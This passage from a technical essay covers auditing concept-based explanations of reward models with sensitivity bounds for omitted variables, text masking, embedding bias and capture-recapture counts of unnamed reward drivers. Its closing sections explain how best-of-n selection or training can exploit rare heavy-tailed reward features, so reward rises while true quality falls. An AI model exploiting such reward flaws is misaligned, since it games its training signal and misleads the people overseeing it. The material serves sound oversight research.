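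### Whether named concepts are fair benchmarks

Benchmarking assumes that we can learn about the unmeasured variables from the measured ones. That is doubtful for a concept vocabulary, because people or language models list only the concepts they notice. If strong drivers are easier to notice, each unnamed driver is weaker than length, and length is a cautious benchmark for any one of them. But some drivers go unnoticed for reasons other than weakness. A model's writing style is hard to put into words, and few people would think to check for triple spaces. Many weak drivers could also have a larger combined effect than length, and the combined effect is what matters in the extreme scenario.

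Cinelli and colleagues allow a group of variables to serve as one benchmark, so an auditor could ask whether everything off the list is as strong as length, formatting and politeness together. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) avoids choosing particular variables as the benchmark. It suggests leaving out every possible set of d measured variables in turn, averaging the confounding that results, and reporting the largest d for which the robustness value is at least as high as this average. The features of a sparse autoencoder would suit this method better than a handwritten list, since nobody chose them for being noticeable. They are still not a random sample, because the autoencoder learns the features that best reconstruct its input.

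Auditors of reward models can also measure the bias for some concepts, which economists seldom can. If clean edits show that adding a citation raises the reward by 0.2 and the regression coefficient is 0.7, the bias is 0.5, and the formula implies that G explains 25% of the variation in source-citing. Repeating this for a dozen easily edited concepts would give the auditor a range of values for G from the same reward model. That range could serve as a benchmark for concepts that are hard to edit, although those might differ in other ways.

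Another objection is that the named concepts may be related to the unnamed drivers. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, give the example of a wage regression that controls for parents' education but omits ability. The two are surely correlated, so "as important as parents' education" could refer to all of ability or only to the part that parents' education doesn't predict. Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas use only the second part. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025), which uses the same kind of partial R², advises researchers to think about that part when they choose values. This keeps the algebra correct but requires an unnatural judgement, because few people have a view about how much confidence matters after removing the part of it that length, politeness and 30 other concepts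 predict.

Diegert and colleagues propose a ratio that avoids the subtraction. They regress the variable of interest on all the observed and unobserved variables together and divide the standard deviation of the unobserved variables' combined contribution by that of the observed variables' contribution. The breakdown point is the smallest ratio that could overturn the result. It allows any correlation between the two groups of variables, and the unobserved ones may affect the outcome as strongly as they like, which suits a deterministic reward model. If R² is the share of the concept's variation that the other named concepts explain, the breakdown point for a weight of zero is

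√(f²(1 − R²)/(R² + f²)).

With f = 0.1 and an R² of 0.20, this comes to 0.195, so the unnamed drivers would need only about a fifth of the named concepts' combined influence on source-citing to reduce its weight to zero.

The choice of measure can change whether a published result appears robust to omitted variables. Diegert and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether life on the American frontier made people more individualistic. The original researchers had used Oster's method to argue that omitted variables did not affect their conclusions. In the reanalysis, results based on questionnaires were often sensitive to omitted variables, while those based on elections and property taxes held up. The objection about related controls does not apply to every method, however. In their axiomatic comparison, Diegert and colleagues prove that Cinelli and Hazlett's ratios, like their own, approach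 1 when a researcher observes a random half of the variables. Both also rise when the researcher observes fewer than half.

Some auditors may prefer to rerun the regression with other judges, prompts or vocabularies and see whether the weights change. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) found such checks in at least 52 of the 56 papers that one economics journal published in 2023, usually with an informal conclusion that the results were similar. Prallon replaces that conclusion with a robustness radius, the smallest distance from the main estimate within which all the alternative estimates could plausibly lie. One study of pay-setting and wages reported "largely consistent" results across weighting schemes, but the radius was about three-quarters of the main estimate in one specification.

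A small radius would show that the auditor's own choices matter little. Prallon cautions that it may be uninformative about omitted variables, because the bias from observed choices need not resemble the bias from unobserved ones. For example, five judges can agree on a weight for source-citing even if all five weights include the effect of confidence.

### Beyond linear regression

So far the bounds have applied to the coefficients of a linear regression. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend them to flexible models, including ones fitted by machine learning, and to other quantities, such as the average effect of a yes-or-no concept. The bound is

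|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × S.

S is a scale that the auditor estimates from the data. In the simplest case, it is the ratio s_r/s_c from the linear formula. C_Y is the square root of the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted variables explain, and C_D measures how much they improve predictions of the concept. Omitting these variables causes one error in predicting the outcome and another in the weights that turn outcomes into an effect, and ρ is the absolute value of the correlation between the two errors.

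ρ is always 1 in a linear regression with a single omitted variable, but it can be much lower in a flexible model. In an extreme example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the variable of interest is the square of an omitted variable that is symmetric around zero. The omitted variable completely determines the variable of interest and explains all the remaining variation in the outcome, but it causes no bias because its positive and negative values cancel out.

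Suppose half of the responses an auditor examines contain a list, the named concepts don't predict which ones do, and responses with a list score 0.8 points higher on average. The named concepts leave a variance of 0.5 in the reward unexplained. An auditor who could measure the unnamed drivers would put the chance of a list at 80% for half of the responses and 20% for the other half.

For an average effect like this one, C_D depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The variance of a yes-or-no concept is p(1 − p), where p is its probability. Knowing the unnamed drivers would lower this variance from 0.25 to 0.16 and raise the precision from 4 to 6.25, so C_D = √(6.25/4 − 1) = 0.75. The scale S is √(0.5 × 4) = 1.41, and C_Y is 1 because the reward model is deterministic. The bias is then at most 1.06ρ. If ρ could be as high as 1, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.26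 to 1.86. If ρ is at most 0.5, the true effect is between 0.27 and 1.33, so it must be positive.

A lot therefore depends on ρ, which the auditor can't observe. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) sets it to 0.5, which is conservative compared with the values estimated for the observed confounders. In that paper, one observed feature was much stronger than the robustness value, so a similar unobserved confounder was plausible. But the feature's own ρ was well below 0.5, and a confounder with a ρ of 0.1 would cause far less bias.

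Auditors who don't want to assume anything about ρ can set it to 1. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the resulting bound sometimes can't be tightened without further assumptions. This is the case when the remaining variation in both the concept and the outcome is normally distributed with constant variance, because some omitted variable consistent with the data could then produce almost any combination of the three unknown terms.

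The bound becomes useless if the omitted variables predict the concept almost perfectly. If the chance of a list given those variables is either 99% or 1%, C_D rises from 0.75 to 4.9, and the bias could be as large as 7 points. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) adapts the bound to text, where this is a serious risk.

### Use on language models so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work that applies these tools to explanations of reward models. The closest work applies them to other questions about language models.

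Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use Chernozhukov and colleagues' bound to estimate how badly a model could perform on texts unlike those it was trained on. The omitted variables are whatever the model's numerical representation of a text leaves out, along with facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. When labels for the new texts are available, Lin and colleagues also adjust the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst-case performance matches the actual performance. An auditor who infers the strength of G from the gap between edits and a regression would do something similar.

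*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studies how language models compare two entities, and which cues sway their answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* reports E-values, which are a counterpart of the robustness value for risk ratios. A risk ratio is the probability of an outcome when a cue is present divided by its probability when the cue is absent. For a risk ratio RR of at least 1,

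E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the cue and the outcome to explain the effect away. The order of the two entities had an E-value of 3.28 in one small model, so only a strong confounder could account for its effect. The E-values for popularity and for how often words occur together were only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a fairly weak confounder might be enough to explain those effects.

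Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas don't apply directly to logistic regressions on choices, which is another reason to regress a reward model's margins instead. Researchers can then calculate the robustness value and the extreme scenario from just the t-statistic and the degrees of freedom, so adding both results to a table of concept weights would take almost no extra work.

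## Bounds when the omitted variable is in the text

An unnamed driver of a reward model is in the text, but the concept scores omit it. An auditor can therefore describe the same responses more fully, for example with an embedding, and see how much better this predicts the reward and each named concept. The improvement measures only part of the omitted variable's strength, because an embedding loses information too.

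Political scientists face the same problem in experiments with texts. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call the tone of a campaign advertisement a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing the text. Assigning advertisements to voters at random makes the groups of voters comparable, but the advertisements can still differ in more than tone. If negative advertisements also contain less about policy, the experiment mixes the effect of tone with the effect of policy content. To attribute the effect to tone alone, a researcher has to assume that the texts' other properties either have no effect on voters or are unrelated to tone.

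Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% used designs in which an unmeasured property of the text could account for the result, and 97% used only one text per condition. The effect in a single text may also depend on that text's other properties, so Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions.

### Isolated effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael define the effect of one attribute precisely in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They divide a text into a yes-or-no attribute a, such as whether it cites a source, and the rest of the text, b. If Y(a, b) is the outcome for a text with those two parts, the isolated effect is

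τ = average of Y(1, b) − Y(0, b),

where b follows the same distribution in both terms. A plain comparison of texts with and without citations lets b differ between the two groups, which causes omitted variable bias.

The researcher can take the distribution of b from the whole dataset or only from the texts that have the attribute. The second option requires fewer comparisons. If the attribute is having a citation, each text with a citation needs comparable texts without one, but texts without a citation don't need comparable texts with one.

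Nobody can write down all of b, so the researcher replaces it with a shorter description, such as a list of word categories or an embedding. One model predicts the outcome from the attribute and the description. A second model predicts p, the chance that a text has the attribute, from the description alone. Texts with the attribute get a weight of 1/p, and texts without it get −1/(1 − p). The combined estimate is unbiased if either model matches the one that the full text would give.

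If the description leaves out something relevant, neither model may match. The error then has a limit, which the three researchers adapt from Chernozhukov and colleagues' bound:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

Here σ² is the mean squared error in predicting the outcome, which the paper calls fidelity, and ν² is the mean squared weight, which it calls overlap. Lower is better for both. The researcher can estimate σ and ν but has to choose C_Y and C_D, the strengths of the omitted information on the outcome and attribute sides.

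They also define a robustness value, |τ|/(σν), which is the product of C_Y and C_D at which the bound first reaches zero. It differs from Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, which is a share of variation and can't exceed 1. In a linear regression, the new value is the f of the earlier formulas. The concept weight with a t-statistic of 10 and 10,000 degrees of freedom has a robustness value of 0.1 by this definition and 0.095 by Cinelli and Hazlett's. The gap widens for stronger effects, and at f = 1 the values are 1 and 0.62.

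### Two tests with known answers

The first test used Amazon reviews. The researchers took ten categories from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into groups such as "home" and "netspeak" (internet slang), and generated an artificial count of helpful votes from them, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated that effect while controlling for two to nine of the other categories.

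The estimates came closer to the truth as the number of controls rose from two to nine, although for several categories they didn't improve until after about five. The researchers suspect that the third to fifth controls added little information about the votes. With more controls, predictions of the outcome improved and overlap got worse, but the robustness value rose overall.

This test is favourable because nine controls complete the list, whereas a real vocabulary is never complete. Even so, adding controls did not always help. When the outcome was nonlinear, the robustness value for netspeak was steady up to six controls and then fell sharply, and the estimate began to move away from the true value. With the last control added, the model could predict netspeak so well that few comparable reviews remained.

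The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The attribute was which drug the writer took, and the outcome was whether they lost more than 5% of their starting weight. A clinical trial provided the true effect. The researchers described the posts in about a dozen ways, including word categories, embeddings and seven health-related facts that GPT-3.5 extracted.

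Every 95% confidence interval included both the true effect and zero, so none of the descriptions showed which drug worked better. The GPT-3.5 facts and a set of word categories scored with the help of a language model had the highest robustness values. The facts gave a cautious estimate, and the word categories gave one very close to the trial's. Some estimates of ν² were negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. The researchers attributed this to noise.

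To test how sensitive the word-category estimate was to omitted information, they removed information on purpose and recalculated C_Y and C_D. Dropping the category for exercise, for example, moved the lower bound closer to zero but left it well above. Masking drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts lowered the bound much more, but it stayed positive. That bound applies only to the point estimate, and sampling error alone was enough to make the sign uncertain. Removing known information in this way is a form of benchmarking, and an auditor could do the same with length.

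### When comparable texts run out

A richer description leaves out less, but it also predicts the concept better, which eventually widens the bound. In the earlier example, half of an auditor's responses contain a list. The table gives invented figures for three descriptions of the rest of each response.

| Description | Unexplained variance in reward (σ²) | Chance that a response has a list | σν |
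|---|---|---|---|
| A few concepts | 0.50 | 50% for all | 1.41 |
| Many concepts | 0.20 | 80% for half, 20% for half | 1.12 |
| Embedding | 0.02 | 99% for half, 1% for half | 1.42 |

The embedding explains nearly all of the reward, which makes σ small, but ν rises enough that σν is no smaller than with a few concepts. Among responses that almost always have a list, a rare response without one gets a weight of 100, so the estimate depends on a few unusual texts. The omitted information may add less once the embedding is included, which would lower C_Y and C_D and narrow the bound, but the auditor can't confirm this from σ and ν.

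Overlap depends on more than the number of dimensions. In the weight-loss data, the MPNet embedding had much worse overlap than two others with the same number of dimensions. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved its overlap and moved its estimate inside the clinical trial's confidence interval.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how many comparable texts can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the concept from the representation. For any margin α below one half,

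share of texts whose chance of having the concept is between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α.

Even the best classifier errs at least a fraction α of the time on texts in that middle range, so the range contains at most R/α of all texts. If a classifier can tell from an embedding, with 99% accuracy, whether a response cites a source, then R is at most 0.01. At most 10% of responses then have between a 10% and a 90% chance of citing a source, given their embeddings. An auditor can calculate this limit in advance, because the error rate of any classifier on new texts is an upper estimate of R.

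To fix this, they remove the words that define the concept before computing the representation. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" then differ only in product. The outcome still comes from the original text. They prove that masking preserves overlap if the masked text adds no information about the concept once the true confounders are known. For example, if the chance of a citation given the confounders alone is always between 10% and 90%, the chance given the masked text is an average of those chances, so it stays in the same range.

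In 1,000 simulations with topic models, which describe a document by its mix of subjects, the unmasked representation gave 99.98% of documents an estimated chance of having the concept below 10% or above 90%. Masking reduced this share to 1.7%. An estimator that weights documents by these chances had a bias of 0.090 without masking and 0.009 with it, compared with 0.110 for no adjustment. LEACE, a method that erases every linear trace of a concept from a representation, restored overlap, but the bias went back to 0.110 because confounders predict the concept by definition, and erasing everything that predicts it erases them too.

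Deleting words suits topic models, which ignore word order. For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace the words with a blank marker, which weakens the guarantee because the number and position of the blanks can reveal the concept. They train the model on masked text, then apply it to the original text, which worked better in their tests than applying it to masked text. On Amazon reviews with artificial yes-or-no outcomes, this reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak, and from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. The masked model put the chance of positive sentiment between 10% and 90% for at least 96% of reviews, compared with 2.2% for a competing model given every word. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of masking, because the training also penalised estimates outside that range.

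In one application, they studied expressed confidence by comparing heavily hedged consumer complaints to a US regulator with lightly hedged ones. Companies replied on time to the heavily hedged complaints 3.3 percentage points less often. After the group masked hedges and words such as "really", the estimated difference was 0.6 points lower, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points lower to 2.3 points higher.

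Masking works less well for concepts that have no fixed word list. Source-citing has some typical phrases, but "Darwin thought otherwise" cites a source without using any of them. Helpfulness has no defining words at all. An incomplete list leaves traces of the concept in the text. Broadening the list to catch them deletes evidence about confounders, because a phrase like "according to a 2019 survey" also contributes to a response's confident tone. Neubrander and colleagues give a formula for how the remaining traces reduce overlap, but nobody can estimate its inputs directly.

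A word list is also a codebook, and Egami and colleagues warn that researchers are tempted to give a narrow measure a very general label. For example, masking hedging words measures the effect of those words, not of confidence in general.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, avoid the shortage of comparable texts by using the data to choose the feature. They search for the text feature with the largest effect on the outcome, and allow only features whose chance of being present stays away from 0 and 1. People then name the feature by comparing texts that score high and low on it. In their example, a university instructor wants to know which way of writing a course description attracts students. An auditor might use such a search to look for unnamed drivers, but it doesn't help with a concept the auditor has already chosen.

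### What an embedding leaves behind

An embedding can preserve overlap, leaving plenty of comparable texts, and still miss a confounder. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) calculates the false association that results.

Their example is an online discussion in which polite replies get more votes. A researcher wants to know whether politeness and votes are related given the content of the original post, so controls for an embedding of the post. Suppose the embedding represents the post's topic well but its opinion poorly. If the opinion affects both politeness and votes, the two stay correlated after the adjustment, even if they are unrelated given the full post.

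Call the two variables X and Y. The discarded part of X is the difference between the best prediction of X from the full text and the best prediction from the embedding, and the discarded part of Y is the same difference for Y. When X and Y are unrelated given the full text, the correlation that remains after adjusting for the embedding has the size

|λ| × √(R²_X × R²_Y).

λ is the correlation between the two discarded parts. R²_X is the share of the variation in X left over by the embedding that the full text would explain, and R²_Y is the same share for Y. The formula follows because each leftover consists of a discarded part and noise. The noise in X is unrelated to everything in Y's leftover, so only the discarded parts can produce a correlation. The formula doesn't assume a linear model.

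If R²_X is 0.20, R²_Y is 0.05 and λ is 0.7, the false correlation is 0.07, which is about seven standard errors from zero with 10,000 observations. The false correlation disappears if the embedding keeps everything relevant to X or everything relevant to Y, or if what it misses about X is unrelated to what it misses about Y.

A researcher can allow for the bias by assuming an upper limit on √(R²_X × R²_Y), called the tolerance. The tolerance is 0.091 if, for both variables, predicting from the embedding instead of the full text raises the mean squared error by at most 10%. Thams and Lundborg give the example of a correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02. An ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.00000001, but with a tolerance of 0.091 the p-value is about 0.07. They define another robustness value as the smallest tolerance at which the result stops being significant, here about 0.087.

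The data can show that a tolerance is too small but never that it is large enough. Adding a second embedding gives only a lower bound on how much the first one missed, because the two together may still miss something in the full text.

Even the lower bound can be hard to estimate. In an experiment with 15,521 newsgroup posts, Thams and Lundborg built the data so that a second, 768-dimensional embedding contained everything the first had missed. The true value of √(R²_X × R²_Y) was 0.109, but the typical estimate from the second embedding was zero at every sample size up to 10,000, because fitting 768 extra coefficients added more error than the new information removed. Thams and Lundborg recommend reducing the text to a single prediction of each variable, made on separate data.

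In their most telling experiment, they had the language model Qwen3-1.7B write a reader's comment on each of 3,000 posts and, in a separate call, a summary of the post for a newsletter. X was the sentiment of the comment and Y the sentiment of the summary. Neither call had access to the other's output, so X and Y were independent given the post.

Without adjustment, the correlation was 0.516. Two standard embeddings reduced it only to 0.215 and 0.232. Qwen's own hidden states did no better with either 64 or 768 dimensions, and every embedding the researchers tried produced false positives. The researchers suggest that averaging the hidden states over the post may lose information, or that 3,000 posts were too few to fit the regressions well.

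Qwen wrote 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for each post. Averaging the sentiment scores over these shows how much of each score depends on the post, which gives the true size of the discarded parts. The correlation λ was between 0.64 and 0.72, and the formula predicted the false correlation to within 0.006 for every embedding. A test with the exact bias as its tolerance had about the right error rate. Setting the tolerance to √(R²_X × R²_Y), which assumes λ = 1, produced no false positives but detected only the strongest real relationships. Halving that tolerance brought back nearly all the false positives.

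Controlling for an embedding can also hide part of a real association. In 49,050 Reddit replies, the correlation between a reply's politeness and its votes was 0.094 among replies to the same comment, a comparison that holds the comment fixed without representing it. When the researchers controlled for embeddings of the comment instead, the correlation was between 0.062 and 0.072. Pairing responses to the same prompt likewise holds everything in the prompt fixed.

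### Applying the bounds to a reward model

None of these papers studies reward models, so what follows extends their formulas to a new case.

If the auditor holds the complete response fixed, the reward and the source-citing score are also fixed, which leaves nothing to compare. The auditor therefore needs to hold fixed the response with its citations masked. Suppose that masking removes only the citations.

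Take the version of the running example in which each unit of source-citing lowers the reward by 0.2, confidence has an effect of 1.0, and the two correlate at 0.5. Suppose an embedding of the masked response captures three-quarters of the variation in confidence. The auditor can regress the margin on source-citing alone or add the embedding:

| | Source-citing alone | With the embedding |
|---|---|---|
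| Reported weight (true value −0.20) | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Robustness value, \|τ\|/(σν) | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Share of remaining variation in source-citing that the missing part of confidence explains | 25% | 7.7% |
| False correlation if the reward model ignored citations | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The embedding corrects the sign but lowers the robustness value, because that value depends on the size of the estimate, which the bias had made larger. An auditor who picked the description with the highest robustness value would have picked the one with the wrong sign. The robustness value measures how much further omission it would take to overturn an estimate, and either a large effect or a large bias can make it high.

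The last row comes from Thams and Lundborg's formula. The reward model is deterministic, so the full text explains all the variation in reward that the embedding doesn't, and R²_Y is 1. Only confidence is missing, so λ is also 1. With both equal to 1, the false correlation is the square root of the share in the row above. Capturing three-quarters of the variation in confidence removes less than half of the false correlation.

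The embedding explains 19% of the variation in source-citing, more than the 11% threshold calculated earlier for a reported weight of +0.30 in the first regression. The auditor therefore knows that the text contains a confounder strong enough to make the sign of that weight unreliable. If the embedding had explained only 5%, the auditor could not have concluded that the sign was safe, because the part of the text that the embedding misses might explain the other 6% needed to reach the threshold.

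Controlling for the reward model's own hidden states would hide the effect of source-citing, even though they contain whatever the model responds to, named or not, which a general-purpose embedding may not. The reward is a linear function of the last hidden state h, so if the auditor regresses the margin on source-citing and the difference in h, the fit is perfect and source-citing gets a weight of zero, whatever its true effect, because h already includes that effect. The hidden state probably also reveals whether the response has a citation, so by Neubrander and colleagues' theorem few comparable responses would be left.

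Imai and Nakamura (2026) deal with a similar difficulty in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, where they estimate how a feature of a political candidate's biography, such as military service, affects voters' ratings. A language model writes the biographies, or repeats existing ones word for word, and the researchers record its hidden states. A neural network then compresses these into a "deconfounder", a short summary of everything else in the text that affects the ratings. The researchers control for this summary rather than the hidden states themselves, and predict military service from it alone. In simulations, this gave less bias than earlier methods based on embeddings.

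The method assumes that the feature can change without changing the confounders, and that neither determines the other. With a reward model, the network would have to separate the citation's contribution to h from the contribution of everything else. That is hard to check, because the last hidden state exists to produce one score and may combine the two contributions.

Masking first avoids part of this difficulty. The auditor runs the reward model on the masked response and uses the resulting hidden state, h⁻, as the description. In the example, h⁻ contains confidence exactly as the reward model represents it, and a regression on source-citing and h⁻ returns the correct −0.2. Qwen's hidden states failed in the experiment on generated text because they did not determine the summary's sentiment. Here, h⁻ determines the masked response's reward, so it keeps everything relevant to one of the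 two variables, which is enough to remove the false correlation.

This is close to an editing test, since masking a response edits it, and it has the same weakness. If the cited phrase carries 0.3 units of confidence, the reported weight is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, and the sign is wrong again. The blanks may also affect the score, since reward models rarely receive text with gaps. A placebo edit would show how large this effect is. The auditor should also train a classifier to predict source-citing from h⁻. If the classifier is almost always right, the pattern of blanks probably reveals which responses cite sources, and few comparable responses remain.

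## What an auditor can say about the remainder

The bounds so far limit the error in one concept's weight. A developer about to train a chatbot against a reward model also wants to know how much the explanation misses overall. An auditor can make several defensible statements about this, each with its own assumption, but none of them bounds the harm that training could do.

### Statements from a random sample

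The simplest thing an auditor can report is how often the concept regression and the reward model rank a pair of responses differently. To estimate this rate, the auditor fits the regression on one set of pairs, draws new pairs at random from a stated population, and counts the disagreements. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of finding no disagreements in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 pairs, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so an auditor who finds none can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The upper limit is roughly 3/n, so finding none in 3,000 pairs would put the rate below 0.1%.

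Current explanations are much less accurate than this. Calderon and colleagues reached 70% accuracy on two reward models. At that accuracy, 300 pairs would contain about 90 disagreements, and the 95% interval for the disagreement rate would be 25% to 35%.

The bound requires random, independent sampling but no assumption about unnamed drivers. Three hundred pairs from 30 prompts provide less information than 300 pairs from 300 prompts. A rate measured on customer-service chats may not hold for coding.

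The second statement is the share of variance in the margins that the concepts leave unexplained on new pairs. Random scoring errors and curved relationships that the fit misses can only increase this share, so if the scores don't leak, it is an upper bound on what unnamed drivers add beyond what the named concepts already predict. The total influence of those drivers can be larger. In the earlier example, where source-citing and confidence correlated at 0.95, the remainder was only 7% even though confidence had five times the effect of source-citing.

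Third, an auditor can report how often a search detects planted preferences. If it finds 17 of 20, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 62% to 97%. If it finds all 20, the interval still extends down to 83%.

These intervals apply only to preferences like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than natural ones. A preference has to be described before it can be planted, so a planted preference always has a name, and it is probably less entangled with quality than one the model picked up by itself. Software engineers have the same worry about tests that use a known number of defects. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, call for tests on defects that arose by themselves. One compromise is to reuse real defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes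 experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each document. An auditor could similarly plant preferences that searches have found in other reward models, such as the one for triple spaces. These would still be a favourable sample, because they exclude any preferences that searches missed.

### Estimating how many drivers remain

Two searches of the same reward model give some information about what both missed. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

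Suppose the first search finds n₁ unnamed drivers, the second finds n₂, and m are in both lists. The second search found a share m/n₁ of the first one's drivers. If it found the same share of all the drivers, the total is n₁n₂/m. Chapman's version behaves better with small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

Two searches that list 12 and 10 drivers, with 6 in common, have found 16 different drivers, and the estimated total is 19.4. The usual variance formula gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of 25. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six such estimators for software inspection and preferred Chapman's.

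The estimate fails badly when some drivers are much easier to find than others. In one of El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, two inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Both mostly found the easy ones, so their lists overlapped heavily. With the average counts, the formula estimates about 15 defects, when there are 30. When the estimate was used to decide whether to inspect again, with a target of finding 57% of the defects, the decision was right only 1.9% of the time. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no such model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

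Preferences for lists and for a confident register surely differ at least this much in how hard they are to find. Specialised searches cause the opposite error. If one search covers only formatting and the other only tone, their findings overlap little and the estimate is too high.

A recent use of the method on AI systems shows how hard such failures are to notice. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. In simulations on recorded sessions, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the remaining record could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, though it was barely wider than before.

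Without the final state of the system, which is a different kind of record from the others, Theodoro's interval covered the truth in only 10 of the same 277 runs. Two searches by similar language models may be just as inadequate, so an auditor would do better to pair one of them with a different kind of search, such as a scan of every one-word answer. In one environment, coverage also fell from 94.6% when exact identifiers linked the records to 40.1% when Theodoro matched them by what the actions did. Preferences have no identifiers, so someone has to decide whether "redundant elaboration" and "wordiness" are the same driver.

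Estimating how often undiscovered drivers matter may be more useful than estimating how many there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) takes this approach to software defects, and researchers who test programs with random inputs already use the estimator s/n, where n is the number of observations and s is the number of things seen exactly once. Suppose an auditor reads 200 random pairs that the explanation got wrong, finds the reason for each by editing, and 14 reasons occur only once. About 7% of such pairs then depend on a reason the auditor has not yet seen. If the explanation is wrong on 17% of all pairs, that is about 1.2% of the total. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that the auditor identified each reason correctly, which further edits can check.

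### Why selection changes the population

All these statements describe the population that the auditor sampled, but a reward model is meant to move a chatbot's responses away from that population. The simplest way is best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Training has a similar effect but changes the chatbot itself.

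Suppose a feature appears in 0.5% of responses, so in about 1% of pairs, and adds enough reward that any response with it outscores every response without it. An audit of 300 pairs has a 5% chance of containing no example of it. If users read the highest-scoring of 100 responses to each prompt, 39% of what they read will have the feature, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 has it. A 1% disagreement rate in the audit is compatible with this.

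Normally distributed rewards are less alarming. Let the rewards of responses to one prompt have a variance of 1, and let an independent unnamed driver account for 0.1 of it. Among responses with a reward of r above average, the driver then averages 0.1r. The best of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the driver by 0.251. The driver's own standard deviation is √0.1 = 0.316, so this is a rise of

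0.251/0.316 = 0.79

standard deviations. The selected response has, on average, more of the driver than 79% of ordinary responses do. In general, the rise is the square root of the driver's share of variance times the expected maximum of n draws. For the confident register in the running example, with a quarter of the variance, it is 1.25 standard deviations.

The driver contributes 0.251 of the 2.51 points gained, or 10%, the same as its share of the variance. The two shares match for any n. If rewards were always normally distributed, the remainder would therefore be a good guide to how much of the gain from selection the explanation cannot account for.

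Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide some support for the normal model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, then used the small models' scores to select or reweight responses. A formula derived from choosing among independent normal draws fitted the resulting quality with an R² of 97% to 99%. But average quality can follow such a formula even if one small component of the reward does not.

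### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. The largest value also grows faster with the number of draws than it does for a normal distribution. The largest of 10,000 normal draws is on average only about 1.5 times as far above the mean as the largest of 100. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, which is heavy-tailed, a formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) implies that the typical maximum grows more than fourfold over the same increase in draws.

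Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) splits a reward into true quality and error and studies how quality changes as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent of quality and has light enough tails, quality keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, average quality falls back to where it started, because nearly all the highest scores come from extreme errors. In the second case, a chatbot can also get an arbitrarily high average reward while drifting arbitrarily little from its starting point, because occasional responses with extreme errors are enough to raise the average. The usual penalty on drift doesn't rule this out.

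The same mathematics applies if the named concepts take the place of quality and the remainder takes the place of error. For a simple stand-in, suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature worth 10 points, and everything else is normal with a variance of 0.9. The feature accounts for 10% of the variance, like the normal driver above, but selection treats the two very differently:

| Responses to choose from | Share of reward gain from normal driver | Share of reward gain from rare feature | Selected responses with rare feature |
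|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 83% | 63% |

As the number of responses rises from 100 to 1,000, the gain from everything except the rare feature falls from 2.2 points to 1.3, so stricter selection makes the named qualities worse. The auditor may also fail to measure the 10%, because a sample of 300 pairs has a 55% chance of containing no response with the feature. The remainder would then seem much smaller than it is.

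Training can suddenly make such a feature common. The earlier formula for the optimal chatbot, where τ is the strength of the drift penalty, predicts that about 3% of responses have the feature at τ = 3, 13% at τ = 2, and 96% at τ = 1.

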